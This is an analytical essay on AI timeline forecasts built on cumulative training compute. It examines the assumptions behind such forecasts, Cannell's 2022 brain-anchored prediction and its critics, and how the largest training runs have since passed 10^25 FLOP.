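# When Forecasts of AI Timelines from Cumulative Training Compute Would Break Down

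## What these forecasts assume and how they can fail

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Some forecasters estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, often using the human brain as a reference, and compare that figure with the largest current training runs. The forecast date then depends on how fast training runs grow. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a survey of methods for the research organisation RAND, call Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report the most influential framework of this kind. Cotra's report gave a median date of around 2050.

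Forecasting from compute is attractive because chips, dollars and arithmetic operations are easier to track than intelligence, and because forecasters who use them have to write their assumptions down where others can dispute them. But every error in the steps linking chips to intelligence also affects the forecast date.

### Measuring compute and capability

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, by default counting only the final training run. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, guidance from an industry body, likewise leaves out versions that developers train and then discard. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is two orders of magnitude more than 10^24.

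When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, outsiders estimate it. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that keeps a public database of AI models, gives a rule of thumb in its methods guide, *Estimation*. For the usual kind of language model, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters that goes once through 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If those numbers are private too, estimators multiply the number of chips by their running time and peak speed, then reduce the result because large runs typically achieve only 30 to 50% of peak speed.

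A scaling law is an observed relation between the resources that go into training and the model's error. In its simplest form it is a power law,

$$L = a\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where *C* is training compute and *L*, the loss, measures how badly the model predicts text. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^−α. But the law is about prediction error. Whether lower error turns into the ability to do somebody's job is a separate matter, and for that forecasters need measures of capability.

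One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts models on a single scale even when they have not taken the same tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it. They model the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1, *C_m* is the model's capability (not its compute), *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b sets how steeply scores rise. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only differences between scores carry meaning.

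The other measure is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on software tasks and fits a curve showing how each model's success rate changes with the time people need. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts GPT-5 at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person, and the model is usually several times faster.

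Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with less compute. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) gives an early example. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest experiments grew 300,000-fold and efficiency grew 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5-million-fold. The figure always depends on how performance is measured. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that "four times GPT-4" means the old methods would need four times GPT-4's compute to match a particular score.

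### From a threshold to a date

With a compute threshold *C\**, a present level of compute *C₀* at time *t₀* and a yearly growth factor *g*, the forecast date is

$$T = t_0 + \frac{\log(C^*/C_0)}{\log g}$$

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated on 5 November 2026, gives a growth factor of 5× a year for the training compute of frontier language models since 2020, which is a doubling every 5.2 months, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6× and lists xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

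If the threshold is 10^30 FLOP, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic rather than taken from anyone's estimate, the gap is a factor of 2,000, or 3.3 orders of magnitude. At 0.7 orders of magnitude (5×) a year, it closes in 4.7 years, in spring 2030. Growth of 4× a year would move the date to the start of 2031, and growth of 6× to autumn 2029. A forecaster who counts effective compute multiplies *g* by the yearly gain in efficiency. If that gain were 3×, effective compute would grow 15× a year and reach the threshold in spring 2028.

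Because compute grows exponentially, even a large error in the threshold moves the forecast date by only a few years at the present pace of 5× a year. A threshold that is wrong by a factor of ten moves the date by 1.4 years, and one that is wrong by a factor of a thousand moves it by a little over four. Slower growth would make the same errors shift the date further. If spending stopped rising and compute grew only as fast as chips improve per dollar, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.49× a year since 2023, the thousandfold error would move the date by about 17 years.

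### The five assumptions

A forecast is too early if AGI has not arrived by the predicted date, and too late if AGI arrives before then. Each assumption behind the formula can fail in ways that make the forecast too early or too late.

| Assumption | The forecast is too early if | The forecast is too late if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training compute keeps growing as projected | growth slows | growth speeds up |
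| 2. More compute brings more capability | gains shrink, or some necessary ability never appears | each factor of ten brings more than before |
| 3. Algorithmic gains act as a multiplier on compute | the gains are smaller in large runs than in the tests that measured them | the gains are larger in large runs, or new methods bring abilities that compute alone would not |
| 4. The threshold is roughly right | the true requirement is higher | the true requirement is lower |
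| 5. Outsiders can observe compute and capability | estimates of present compute are too high | estimates of present compute are too low |

The growth assumption has the best record. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models grew about 4× a year from 2010 to 2022, and in 2024 it recommended 4× to 5× as the baseline for projections. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer training runs. That part of the growth is limited, because runs much longer than a year look unlikely. If growth fell to 3× a year, the date in the worked example would slip from spring 2030 to summer 2032. Forecasters would at least have warning of this failure, because the largest runs would fall below the projected line well before the forecast date.

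On the second assumption, Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models that share a training recipe, using three generations of Meta's Llama. A tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units on their capability scale on average, but the estimate varied widely across the generations, from roughly 0.28 to 0.46. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are about 1.05 units apart. If this assumption failed, the line would flatten, and larger training runs would improve models less than forecast. The failure could also affect only some abilities. Yann LeCun, whom Sarma and colleagues cite among those who expect a change of paradigm, argues that language models lack world models and the capacity to plan. If he is right, average scores could keep rising without models gaining those abilities.

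The third assumption is that better algorithms act as a fixed multiplier on compute, but the multiplier may change with scale. In the notation of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), if a new training method given compute *C*/*f*(*C*) matches an old method given *C*, the efficiency multiplier is *f*(*C*). A factor of three measured in small experiments may not hold at larger scales. If *f* rises with scale, the same method might be worth a factor of ten at the frontier, and a forecast that used three would predict too late a date. Techniques that developers apply after the main training run fit the assumption even less well, since they can raise performance a lot for very little compute. Researchers also disagree about how large the multiplier has been.

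There is hardly any direct evidence for the threshold. Sarma and colleagues note that estimates of the brain's computation vary by orders of magnitude, and that forecasters assume the step from brain-equivalent compute to AGI without demonstrating it. Forecasters also get little warning if their threshold is too low, because until training runs reach it, the data can be exactly the same as if the threshold were right.

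The fifth assumption is that training compute and capability can be measured well enough to check the forecasts. Epoch AI grades its compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, each as a 90% interval, and GPT-4 is in the least precise grade. If compute grows 5× a year, a factor of 31 equals about two years of growth, so an error that large could hide a considerable slowdown if only a few training runs are known. Estimates also depend on which compute is counted. In distillation, a small model learns by imitating the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. Counting only the small model's run would greatly overstate how much the compute needed for a given capability has fallen. Capability measurements can also be unreliable. METR warns that time-horizon measurements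 above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Missed dates and broken trends

If AGI has not arrived by spring 2030, that alone will not show which assumption failed, because the forecast combines several unknown quantities and the miss is a single observation. Compute may have grown more slowly than assumed, the assumed threshold may have been too low, or capability may have stopped increasing with compute. A correct forecast would be hardly more informative, since errors can cancel. If compute grew 3× a year and the true requirement was 9 × 10^28 FLOP, AGI would arrive in spring 2030 as forecast, even though the assumed growth rate was wrong and the assumed threshold was eleven times too high.

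Training compute and capability data can help distinguish these cases. If no training run has come near 10^30 FLOP, the most likely explanation is that compute grew more slowly than forecast. If runs have reached 10^30 FLOP and capability has kept rising along the earlier trend, the threshold was probably too low. If runs have reached that level but capability has flattened, the second assumption is doubtful.

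Even evaluators with good access to an AI developer cannot always determine what caused its progress to speed up. METR spent part of 2026 assessing how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It estimated that progress on Anthropic's own capability index had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

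A missed date is also different from a broken trend, which is a change in the rate of progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonable arguments that models might reach an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025. Models were nowhere near that, but progress that year was, if anything, faster than usual. The horizon had been doubling about every 135 days, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 historically.

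Forecasts can also be too conservative. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it, and Cotra already thought the forecast was much too conservative. The 95% interval for METR's estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it is weak evidence about the exact pace of progress.

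The clearest case of a break in a trend is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The first appeared in September 2024. Ho and colleagues show that a forecast extrapolating capability from that month would have been slightly too low over the following year. When they used a program to search for a change in the trend, it found one in spring 2024, a few months before those models, with progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards. But the same procedure also detected an acceleration 38% of the time in simulated data that had none, so a change found in a short series may not be real.

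Many of these forecasts are probability distributions, and the date people quote is the median, so the forecaster gives AGI an even chance of arriving later. If AGI has not arrived a year or two after the median, that is mild evidence against the forecast, or stronger evidence if the distribution was narrow.

### What would count as AGI

People need to agree on what they are forecasting before they can forecast when it will happen. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a difference of 69 years between two descriptions that sound similar.

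Definitions of AGI differ widely in how capable a system must be. OpenAI's charter refers to systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", without specifying what "most" covers. A stricter definition requires AI to match the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Another is based on comparison with a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. On that scale, GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A system could meet the first definition and fail the other two, so whether a forecast was right or too early would depend on the definition used.

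Sarma and colleagues also distinguish when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it visibly affects the economy. A compute threshold bears most directly on the first, because forecasters use it to estimate the date of a training run. Someone who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

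## Cannell's 2022 forecast from total training computation

In 2022 Jacob Cannell, who had argued since 2015 that brains run a general-purpose learning algorithm, published a forecast that gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2032. The forecast relies on one quantity, the total computation a system performs while learning, a measure Cannell applied to both animals and neural networks. His forecast builds on a much older one by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared brains and computers by speed.

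### Moravec's comparison of speeds

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs already did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain takes 10^14 instructions per second.

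Moravec then estimated when that speed would become affordable. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of it, but he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to imitate one person. Humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance was doubling about every year by the late 1990s, and he expected home computers to reach 10^14 instructions per second before 2030.

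Moravec checked the brain estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its chess chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, about 1/30 of the estimate, and Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov used his brain for chess with an efficiency of 1/30. But the agreement is weak evidence for the estimate, because nobody had measured that fraction independently.

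In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls raising the estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold, from 10^12 operations per second in the early 1970s to 10^13 in the mid-1980s (scaling up from the retina by number of neurons) and 10^14 in the 1990s (scaling up by volume). The forecast date barely changed between the 1980s and 1990s versions, because computing was also getting cheaper faster than Moravec had assumed.

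Readers disagree about which year Moravec forecast for strong AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), a critique of brain-based forecasts, gives the year as about 2010, while Cannell reads the same 1988 book, *Mind Children*, as a forecast for around 2028. In the book, Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach the brain's speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The forecast year therefore depends on whether one counts the first machine that is fast enough or the first cheap one.

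The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of Cotra's report and Yudkowsky's critique, takes the date to be 2010. On that reading, Moravec was almost exactly right about the hardware, since computers reached the projected speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow. Alexander, on Cotra's behalf, attributes this to Moravec overlooking training, which takes far more computation than running the finished program. This is a little unfair to the 1998 paper, where Moravec imagined factory supercomputers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's own computer, learning from large training sets and copying the results into the robots. But he did not include training when he calculated the date.

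### From speed to a lifetime total

Processing speed only describes what a finished mind needs in order to run. When Alexander wrote, a Japanese supercomputer could already perform 10^17 FLOP per second, ten times what Cotra estimated a human-level program would use, and there was no such program to run on it. Cannell counted the computation that goes into learning instead:

$$\text{performance} \sim P = C \times T$$

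where *C* is the number of operations in each step of learning, *T* is the number of steps and *P* is the total. For a neural network, *P* is simply its training compute. For an animal, *C* comes from the number of synapses (the connections between neurons) and *T* from the time the animal takes to mature.

Cannell wrote that capability is proportional to *P* but used the formula mainly to rank systems. Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, had twice the training compute of GPT-3, a difference Cannell called minuscule on a logarithmic scale. When a critic asked about counterexamples, Cannell answered that the forecasting model predicts only a correlation.

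The formula requires that the architecture and learning algorithm be flexible and efficient, and that the system's capacity, meaning the number of bits it can store in its connections, be roughly in proportion to the bits of data it learns from. A network with too little capacity cannot hold what the data could teach it, while one with too much wastes computation on connections it doesn't need. Cannell gave the example of an early network for reading handwritten digits, which has about 80 times more capacity than compressed data and is very easy to prune. By Cannell's own figures, though, the ratio of bits taken in to bits of capacity varies widely among animal brains, from about 1 for a cat to 10 for a person, 100 for a honey bee and 1,000 for a roundworm.

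To get the human total, Cannell began with about 2 × 10^14 synapses. They fire about once a second on average, which makes roughly 10^14 synaptic operations per second. A synapse that isn't firing costs the brain very little, whereas a standard artificial network computes every connection at every step, so Cannell judged that a network would need perhaps 10^16 FLOP per second to do the same work. By about the age of 30 a person has lived for 10^9 seconds:

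$$10^{16}\ \text{FLOP per second} \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} = 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Cannell put the uncertainty at around one order of magnitude. The weakest step is from 10^14 to 10^16, because it depends on a judgement about how two kinds of computation compare. Without that step the total would be 10^23, and GPT-3 had already used three times that in 2020. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* gives 10^24 for the same lifetime, based on a speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Cannell argued against higher figures on the grounds that a computer running on the brain's 10 watts could not do much more without breaking thermodynamic limits, but no similar argument rules out lower figures. The uncertainty hardly affects the forecast date, since the whole range from 10^23 to 10^25 corresponds to less than three years of growth at the present pace.

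Cannell estimated every animal's total from a rate of 100 operations per synapse per second. A different rate would leave the animals in the same order but change how all of them compare with the networks. If the rate were a hundred times lower, a raven's total would be below that of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and a person's would be below GPT-3's.

### Brains and networks on one scale

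Cannell placed 17 systems on this scale, eight of them brains or parts of brains and nine of them artificial networks. The selection below also includes Ethereum mining, which Cannell added at the end. Figures for networks that learn from images are for compressed data.

| System | *P* (operations) | Capacity (bits) | Data (bits) | Cannell's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10^11 | 10^5 | 10^8 | Roundworm |
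| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^10 | 10^12 | General robot |
| AlexNet | 5 × 10^17 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^10 | Image classifier |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 10^13 | 10^13 | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^13 | 10^14 | Tools, plans, self-recognition |
| VPT | 5 × 10^22 | 10^10 | 2 × 10^12 | Minecraft |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^12 | 5 × 10^12 | Multi-task language |
| Human | 10^25 | 10^15 | 10^16 | General intelligence |
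| Ethereum mining | 5 × 10^28 | 0 | 0 | Entropy |

The best evidence for the model comes from comparing neural networks with brain regions that do similar jobs. Training CLIP, an OpenAI vision model, took about 10^21 FLOP, which is also Cannell's estimate for an owl monkey's visual cortex. Cannell ranked CLIP's vision between an owl monkey's and a person's. The training compute of GPT-3 and Chinchilla is within a factor of about three of the figure for the human language areas, 10^24 FLOP. Cannell also cited brain-imaging research which found that language models represent words much as those areas do. One reader who was unsure about the animal comparisons found the vision argument hard to dispute.

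Ethereum shows why compute alone does not produce capability. Until September 2022, people who ran this cryptocurrency's network earned money by having their computers race to solve arithmetic puzzles. Cannell estimated that the computation since 2018 equalled three million high-end graphics cards running for five years, or 5 × 10^28 FLOP. That is 5,000 times the human figure, but it produced no capability because the machines had no data to learn from and kept nothing from one puzzle to the next.

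A cryptocurrency-mining computer is easy to exclude because nobody would expect it to become intelligent. The conditions are harder to apply to a system that learns something but less than the model predicts. If this happens in a very large training run, a defender of the model can attribute the shortfall to an inflexible architecture or poor data. Unless someone specifies beforehand what counts as flexible or poor, no single run could refute the model.

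### The forecast and the argument from breakdown

Cannell extrapolated the growth of training compute, allowing for slower progress in chips, to estimate when the largest training runs would match each brain. The model puts AI at the level of a roundworm in the mid-1990s, a honey bee between 2012 and 2016, a raven between 2016 and 2024, and a human between 2026 and 2032. Human-level vision or language should come a little sooner, around 2024 give or take three years, because each needs only part of a brain. The 75% chance of AGI by 2032 is Cannell's own rough judgement, after allowing for what might go wrong.

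Cannell did not expect a larger GPT-3 to become AGI by itself. New algorithms might well be necessary, but researchers have plenty of ideas and too little hardware to test them on, so Cannell expected the algorithms to follow once researchers had enough hardware to run the experiments. On this view, AGI becomes possible at 10^25 FLOP, though achieving it might take several attempts.

Cannell also checked whether the economy could support AGI by then. Replacing half the American workforce, at one high-end chip per AI worker, would take more than 30 million chips a year. Nvidia, the main supplier, would need about $300 billion in yearly data-centre revenue, which it would reach around 2028 if it kept growing at 80% a year. Cannell called the match with the compute forecast a coincidence. This economic estimate has no bearing on whether 10^25 FLOP is enough to create AGI.

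Cannell defends the dates mainly by putting the burden on people who doubt them. If compute has tracked capability from roundworms to GPT-3, and AGI is still decades off, then the relationship has to break down very soon, somewhere around the level of the human brain. Trends do break, and Cannell's example is Dennard scaling. As transistors shrank, they used proportionally less power, so chip makers could raise clock speeds with every generation without overheating the chip. Extrapolating clock speeds worked well until about 2006, when physical constraints that the extrapolation ignored ended the rise. Cannell argued that a breakdown in the compute model would likewise mean that it misses something real about intelligence, and that doubters ought to be able to suggest what.

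The challenge is fair but hard to meet, as the history of chips shows. Moravec describes a wave of articles in 1996 warning that progress in electronics might end within a decade, partly because of heat. He dismissed them because engineers had issued similar warnings in the mid-1970s and been wrong. Clock speeds did stall, almost exactly when the 1996 articles had warned, but computing as a whole kept improving because chip makers turned to many processors working in parallel. Someone in 1998 who knew all about the heat problem could still not have said which trend would break. So if sceptics about AGI cannot name the missing factor, that is only weak evidence that there isn't one.

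### Three possible defeaters

Cannell named three things that could make the forecast wrong: an end to Moore's Law, something exceptional about the human brain, and incentives to avoid general AI.

The end of Moore's Law, the long trend towards more transistors on a chip, would matter if training runs still had to grow much larger, but Cannell thought they did not. Nvidia's H100 chip, which was about to go on sale, could perform up to 3.6 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, six times as many as its predecessor. Cannell calculated that 10^25 FLOP would take less than 1,000 chip-years and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This estimate was cautious, since the run takes about 90 chip-years at peak speed and 180 to 290 at the speeds that large runs usually achieve. Developers have since passed 10^25 FLOP, so a slowdown in chips could now support the sceptic's case only if the true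 threshold is much higher than Cannell's.

Cannell even counted the end of Moore's Law as support for the forecast, because it means chips are approaching the physical limits on energy use that also constrain the brain. A reader objected that people who expect AGI later mostly think the brain has better algorithms, and that efficient chips don't address this. Cannell agreed that a software gap existed and partly explained why nobody had built AGI, but thought the gap was between current networks and brains in general, and that it was closing.

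This concession weakens the reply to the second defeater. Cannell argued that the human brain has no special design. It looks like a scaled-up primate brain, about four times larger than expected for a primate of our size. Its main parts are present in other mammals, and our ancestors had too little time to evolve a new architecture. People had also repeatedly claimed that some ability required a special design, first chess, then vision, then language, but computers had made rapid progress on each with methods that depended heavily on scale. These arguments make a uniquely human ingredient less likely, but they do not address the possibility that all brains, including a cat's, have learning methods that artificial networks lack.

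The long-finned pilot whale is hard to reconcile with the model. It has about twice as many cortical neurons as a person and may have more synapses in total, so its lifetime computation could equal or exceed ours even though it matures sooner. Cannell's explanation was that the open ocean offers little to learn from and few chances to use tools. That may be right, but *P* does not include the learning environment.

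Cannell attributed human success to language, which lets a person learn from a compressed record of what earlier people found out, while an animal has only its own experience. Cannell thought that larger brains allowed our ancestors to start building up this record, which then grew with the population. If so, a modern engineer and a human of 100,000 years ago may have had about the same lifetime computation but very different abilities. Cannell allowed that one could call this an improvement in data quality. An AI developer can supply the same record as training text, so this doesn't count against early AGI, but it does mean that compute explains less of human ability than the table suggests.

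Counting only the operations from birth also leaves out whatever it took for evolution to find the structure of the brain, which, as Alexander points out, already encodes assumptions about what to learn and how. Alexander adds that if 10^24 FLOP were enough, OpenAI ought to have reached human-level AI by accident while building a successor to GPT-3. Cotra gave the lifetime figure only 5% of the weight in Bio Anchors. Cannell replied that the genome can hold only about as much information as a tiny brain, and that evolution learns far more slowly than neurons do. This limits how much evolution could have stored, but even a short description of a good learning algorithm might save an enormous amount of training.

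The third defeater is that companies might prefer not to build AGI. General systems could be dangerous, and people who sympathised with humanlike AI agents might regard a company that profited from them as a slave owner. Companies might therefore stop just short of full generality. Cannell found this somewhat convincing for the near term but expected it to delay AGI by years rather than decades, because AGI would eventually become too cheap and easy for everyone to refrain. A reader thought this the best of the three objections and added that small specialised models are often more practical. Four years later, there is little sign of such restraint at the frontier, where the training compute of general-purpose language models has kept growing. If companies did hold back, the forecast would be too early for a reason unrelated to how capability arises.

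### Whether VPT matched a cat

If AI was due to reach the level of a raven between 2016 and 2024, there should have been a system about as intelligent as a cat by 2022. Cannell proposed VPT, an OpenAI system that plays the video game Minecraft, as an example, and this proposal led to the sharpest dispute with readers.

In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) trained a network to play the game by imitating people in online videos. The videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so the researchers first recorded about 2,000 hours of contractors' play, including key presses, and trained a model to infer a player's actions from the picture. They used this model to label 70,000 hours of video, or eight years of continuous play. They then trained a network with 0.5 billion parameters to imitate the labelled actions, which took about nine days on 720 graphics chips.

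At this stage the network made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Baker and colleagues then trained a smaller version further, first on videos of the opening minutes of the game and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. This version made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, compared with 12% for people with the same goal. It found diamonds in almost 20% of games, compared with 15% for people.

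Cannell first wrote that VPT played as well as expert humans. Rohin Shah, an organiser of BASALT, a competition in which teams adapted VPT to new Minecraft tasks, called this wildly false and asked whether Cannell expected anyone to win its Blue Sky award that year. After reading the rules, Cannell changed the claim to say that VPT could craft diamond tools, and put the chance of a winner at 20%. Cannell would have said 60% if teams had another year of research, no limits on method and as much compute as was used to train VPT. Shah found both numbers reasonable.

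In *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report that 63 teams had to find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen and build a village house. Human judges compared videos of the results in pairs, and these comparisons were converted into scores. The best team averaged 0.73, two expert players averaged 2.17 and 2.43, and the organisers' simple adaptation of VPT scored −0.32. The best team, which relied partly on hand-written scripts, was further from the weaker expert than from the adapted VPT. The prizes that Milani and colleagues list do not include the Blue Sky award. Shah was clearly right about VPT's general skill at Minecraft. The results provide little evidence about Cannell's 60%, because the organisers retrained each finalist's system for at most four days on a single graphics card.

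They also don't settle the comparison with a cat, which Cannell defended with a thought experiment about swapping places. A cat whose brain controlled a Minecraft character could probably not learn to craft diamond tools, whatever rewards it received. A system like VPT, given enough video from cameras on cats' heads, could plausibly learn to do well in a realistic cat simulator with perhaps ten times more compute. Shah doubted that this much compute would be enough if the simulator were as varied as the real world, and suspected that VPT had memorised common human strategies rather than learned to plan. Another reader thought that cats have a modest amount of the general intelligence people have, while VPT's was narrow. A patient owner can teach a cat to respond to commands, but VPT can't learn anything similar.

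Cannell conceded that the cat was more general and probably learned in a way closer to what AGI needs, but still thought VPT might be ahead in the skills that matter for AGI. Many house cats see little more than the inside of one house, and much of their behaviour is instinctive. Shah accepted that the comparison made more sense if it excluded the inherited parts of the cat's brain. By then they disagreed little about VPT and mainly about which of a cat's abilities should count, which the formula *P* = *C* × *T* does not specify.

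One reader thought Gato, a DeepMind system trained on many different tasks, was much less capable than a raven and somewhat less capable than a lizard. Cannell, without looking up its training compute, placed it closer to a raven. In Cannell's table a raven has 2,000 times the lifetime computation of a lizard, so two informed people disagreed about the same system by about three orders of magnitude. Comparisons this uncertain cannot distinguish an AGI threshold of 10^25 FLOP from one of 10^28 FLOP.

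### How much 17 examples can support

Cannell chose the examples semi-randomly, by rough importance, before doing the calculations, and expected hundreds more to give the same result. The ranking was meant to represent what a committee of experts would say, but no such committee was convened. Cannell's case for the model was that it is very simple and still accounts for a great deal of past progress.

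The order of the six whole brains (roundworm, honey bee, lizard, cat, raven, human) is fairly certain, but it doesn't support *P* over simpler measures. Cannell's figures give the same order by number of synapses, time to maturity and storage capacity. Showing that the product of operations and time is what matters would require pairs of animals that the measures rank differently, such as one with a large brain that matures quickly and one with a smaller brain that matures slowly. Elephants and whales are the most promising cases, but Cannell discussed them only in the text, with extra explanations for each.

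Most of the networks in the table do only one kind of task, and Cannell admitted that comparing a Go program with a speech recogniser is mostly meaningless. When networks do the same job, as AlexNet and CLIP do, the one trained with more compute is also years newer and has a better design and more data. Better algorithms could therefore explain part of the improvement that Cannell attributes to compute.

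Cannell's model is about successful systems. Leaving out projects that used a lot of compute and failed makes compute look like a reliable way to get capability. The examples can show at most that capable systems tend to have used a lot of compute.

The wide range of the data also makes the model look better supported than it is. The data span 14 orders of magnitude from roundworm to human, and almost any measure of size would put a worm below a raven. The forecast depends on what happens within one or two orders of magnitude of the human brain, where the table has only a few language models and the human entry. The agreement between CLIP and the monkey's visual cortex is better evidence, because both do roughly the same task with similar total training computation. But it covers only vision, and a system could match each part of the brain separately without being able to combine those abilities.

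### When the model would fail

In a note to the forecast, Cannell wrote that a single project's chance of reaching AGI is close to zero while its training compute is well below the brain's total, and rises along an S-shaped curve as its compute passes that total. A project several orders of magnitude above the brain is unlikely to fail for lack of compute, but it also needs a sufficiently general architecture, training environment and objective. Cannell told a reader to expect many models far above the brain's total that most people would agree are not AGI, since each has only a small chance of success.

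One disappointing model is therefore not a counterexample, but a long series of them would be. If project *i* has probability *p_i* of producing AGI and the projects are independent, the chance that none of them does is

$$\Pr(\text{no AGI}) = \prod_i (1 - p_i)$$

If each project has a 5% chance of success, 20 projects would all fail 36% of the time and 60 projects only 5% of the time. If the chance is 1%, 60 projects would still all fail 55% of the time. Cannell did not say how large the chance is, so we can't tell how many failures would refute the forecast. Projects are also not fully independent, because developers copy one another's methods. If today's networks lack something essential, they probably all lack it, and 60 similar models provide much less evidence than 60 independent trials.

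By July 2025, Grok 4's training compute was already about 50 times Cannell's figure for the brain. A thousand times that figure is 10^28 FLOP, which the largest training run would reach around the middle of 2027 if growth kept its present pace. Other developers would need longer. If many of them then train general systems at that scale and none becomes AGI, Cannell's model will have failed. The most likely reason would be that the brain's way of learning, or what evolution built into it, matters more than the number of operations.

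## Training runs pass the brain's estimated lifetime computation

Cannell forecast that AGI would become possible once a training run reached about 10^25 FLOP, Cannell's estimate of the computation a brain performs in its first 30 years. The largest training runs passed that figure several years ago, so the models they produced are a test of this claim.

### The date of the crossing

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on the hardware and the length of the run. OpenAI's system card dates the end of training to August 2022. Cannell predicted that the largest training run would pass the brain's estimated lifetime computation between 2026 and 2032, but GPT-4's run had probably done so by around the time of that prediction. Even GPT-4's release came three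 years before the predicted window opened. Cannell had expected slower progress in chips to hold training runs back, but it did not.

The GPT-4 figure is an outside estimate, but the date of the crossing hardly depends on it. Inflection AI, a smaller developer, reported its own figure of 10^25 FLOP for a model it announced in November 2023. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models trained with at least that much compute. The table shows some of them, along with two later models.

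| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^25 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 | Low-precision estimate |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1 | Developer's own figure |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4 | High-precision estimate |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 | High-precision estimate |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15 | Speculative |
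| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 50 | Estimate; largest known run |
| Claude Mythos | April 2026 | 3 × 10^26 to 10^27 | 30 to 100 | Speculative |

Some other entries on Epoch AI's list, such as GPT-4o, can't be used to test whether compute predicts capability, because Epoch AI inferred their compute from the models' benchmark scores. It did so because it had too little information about those runs.

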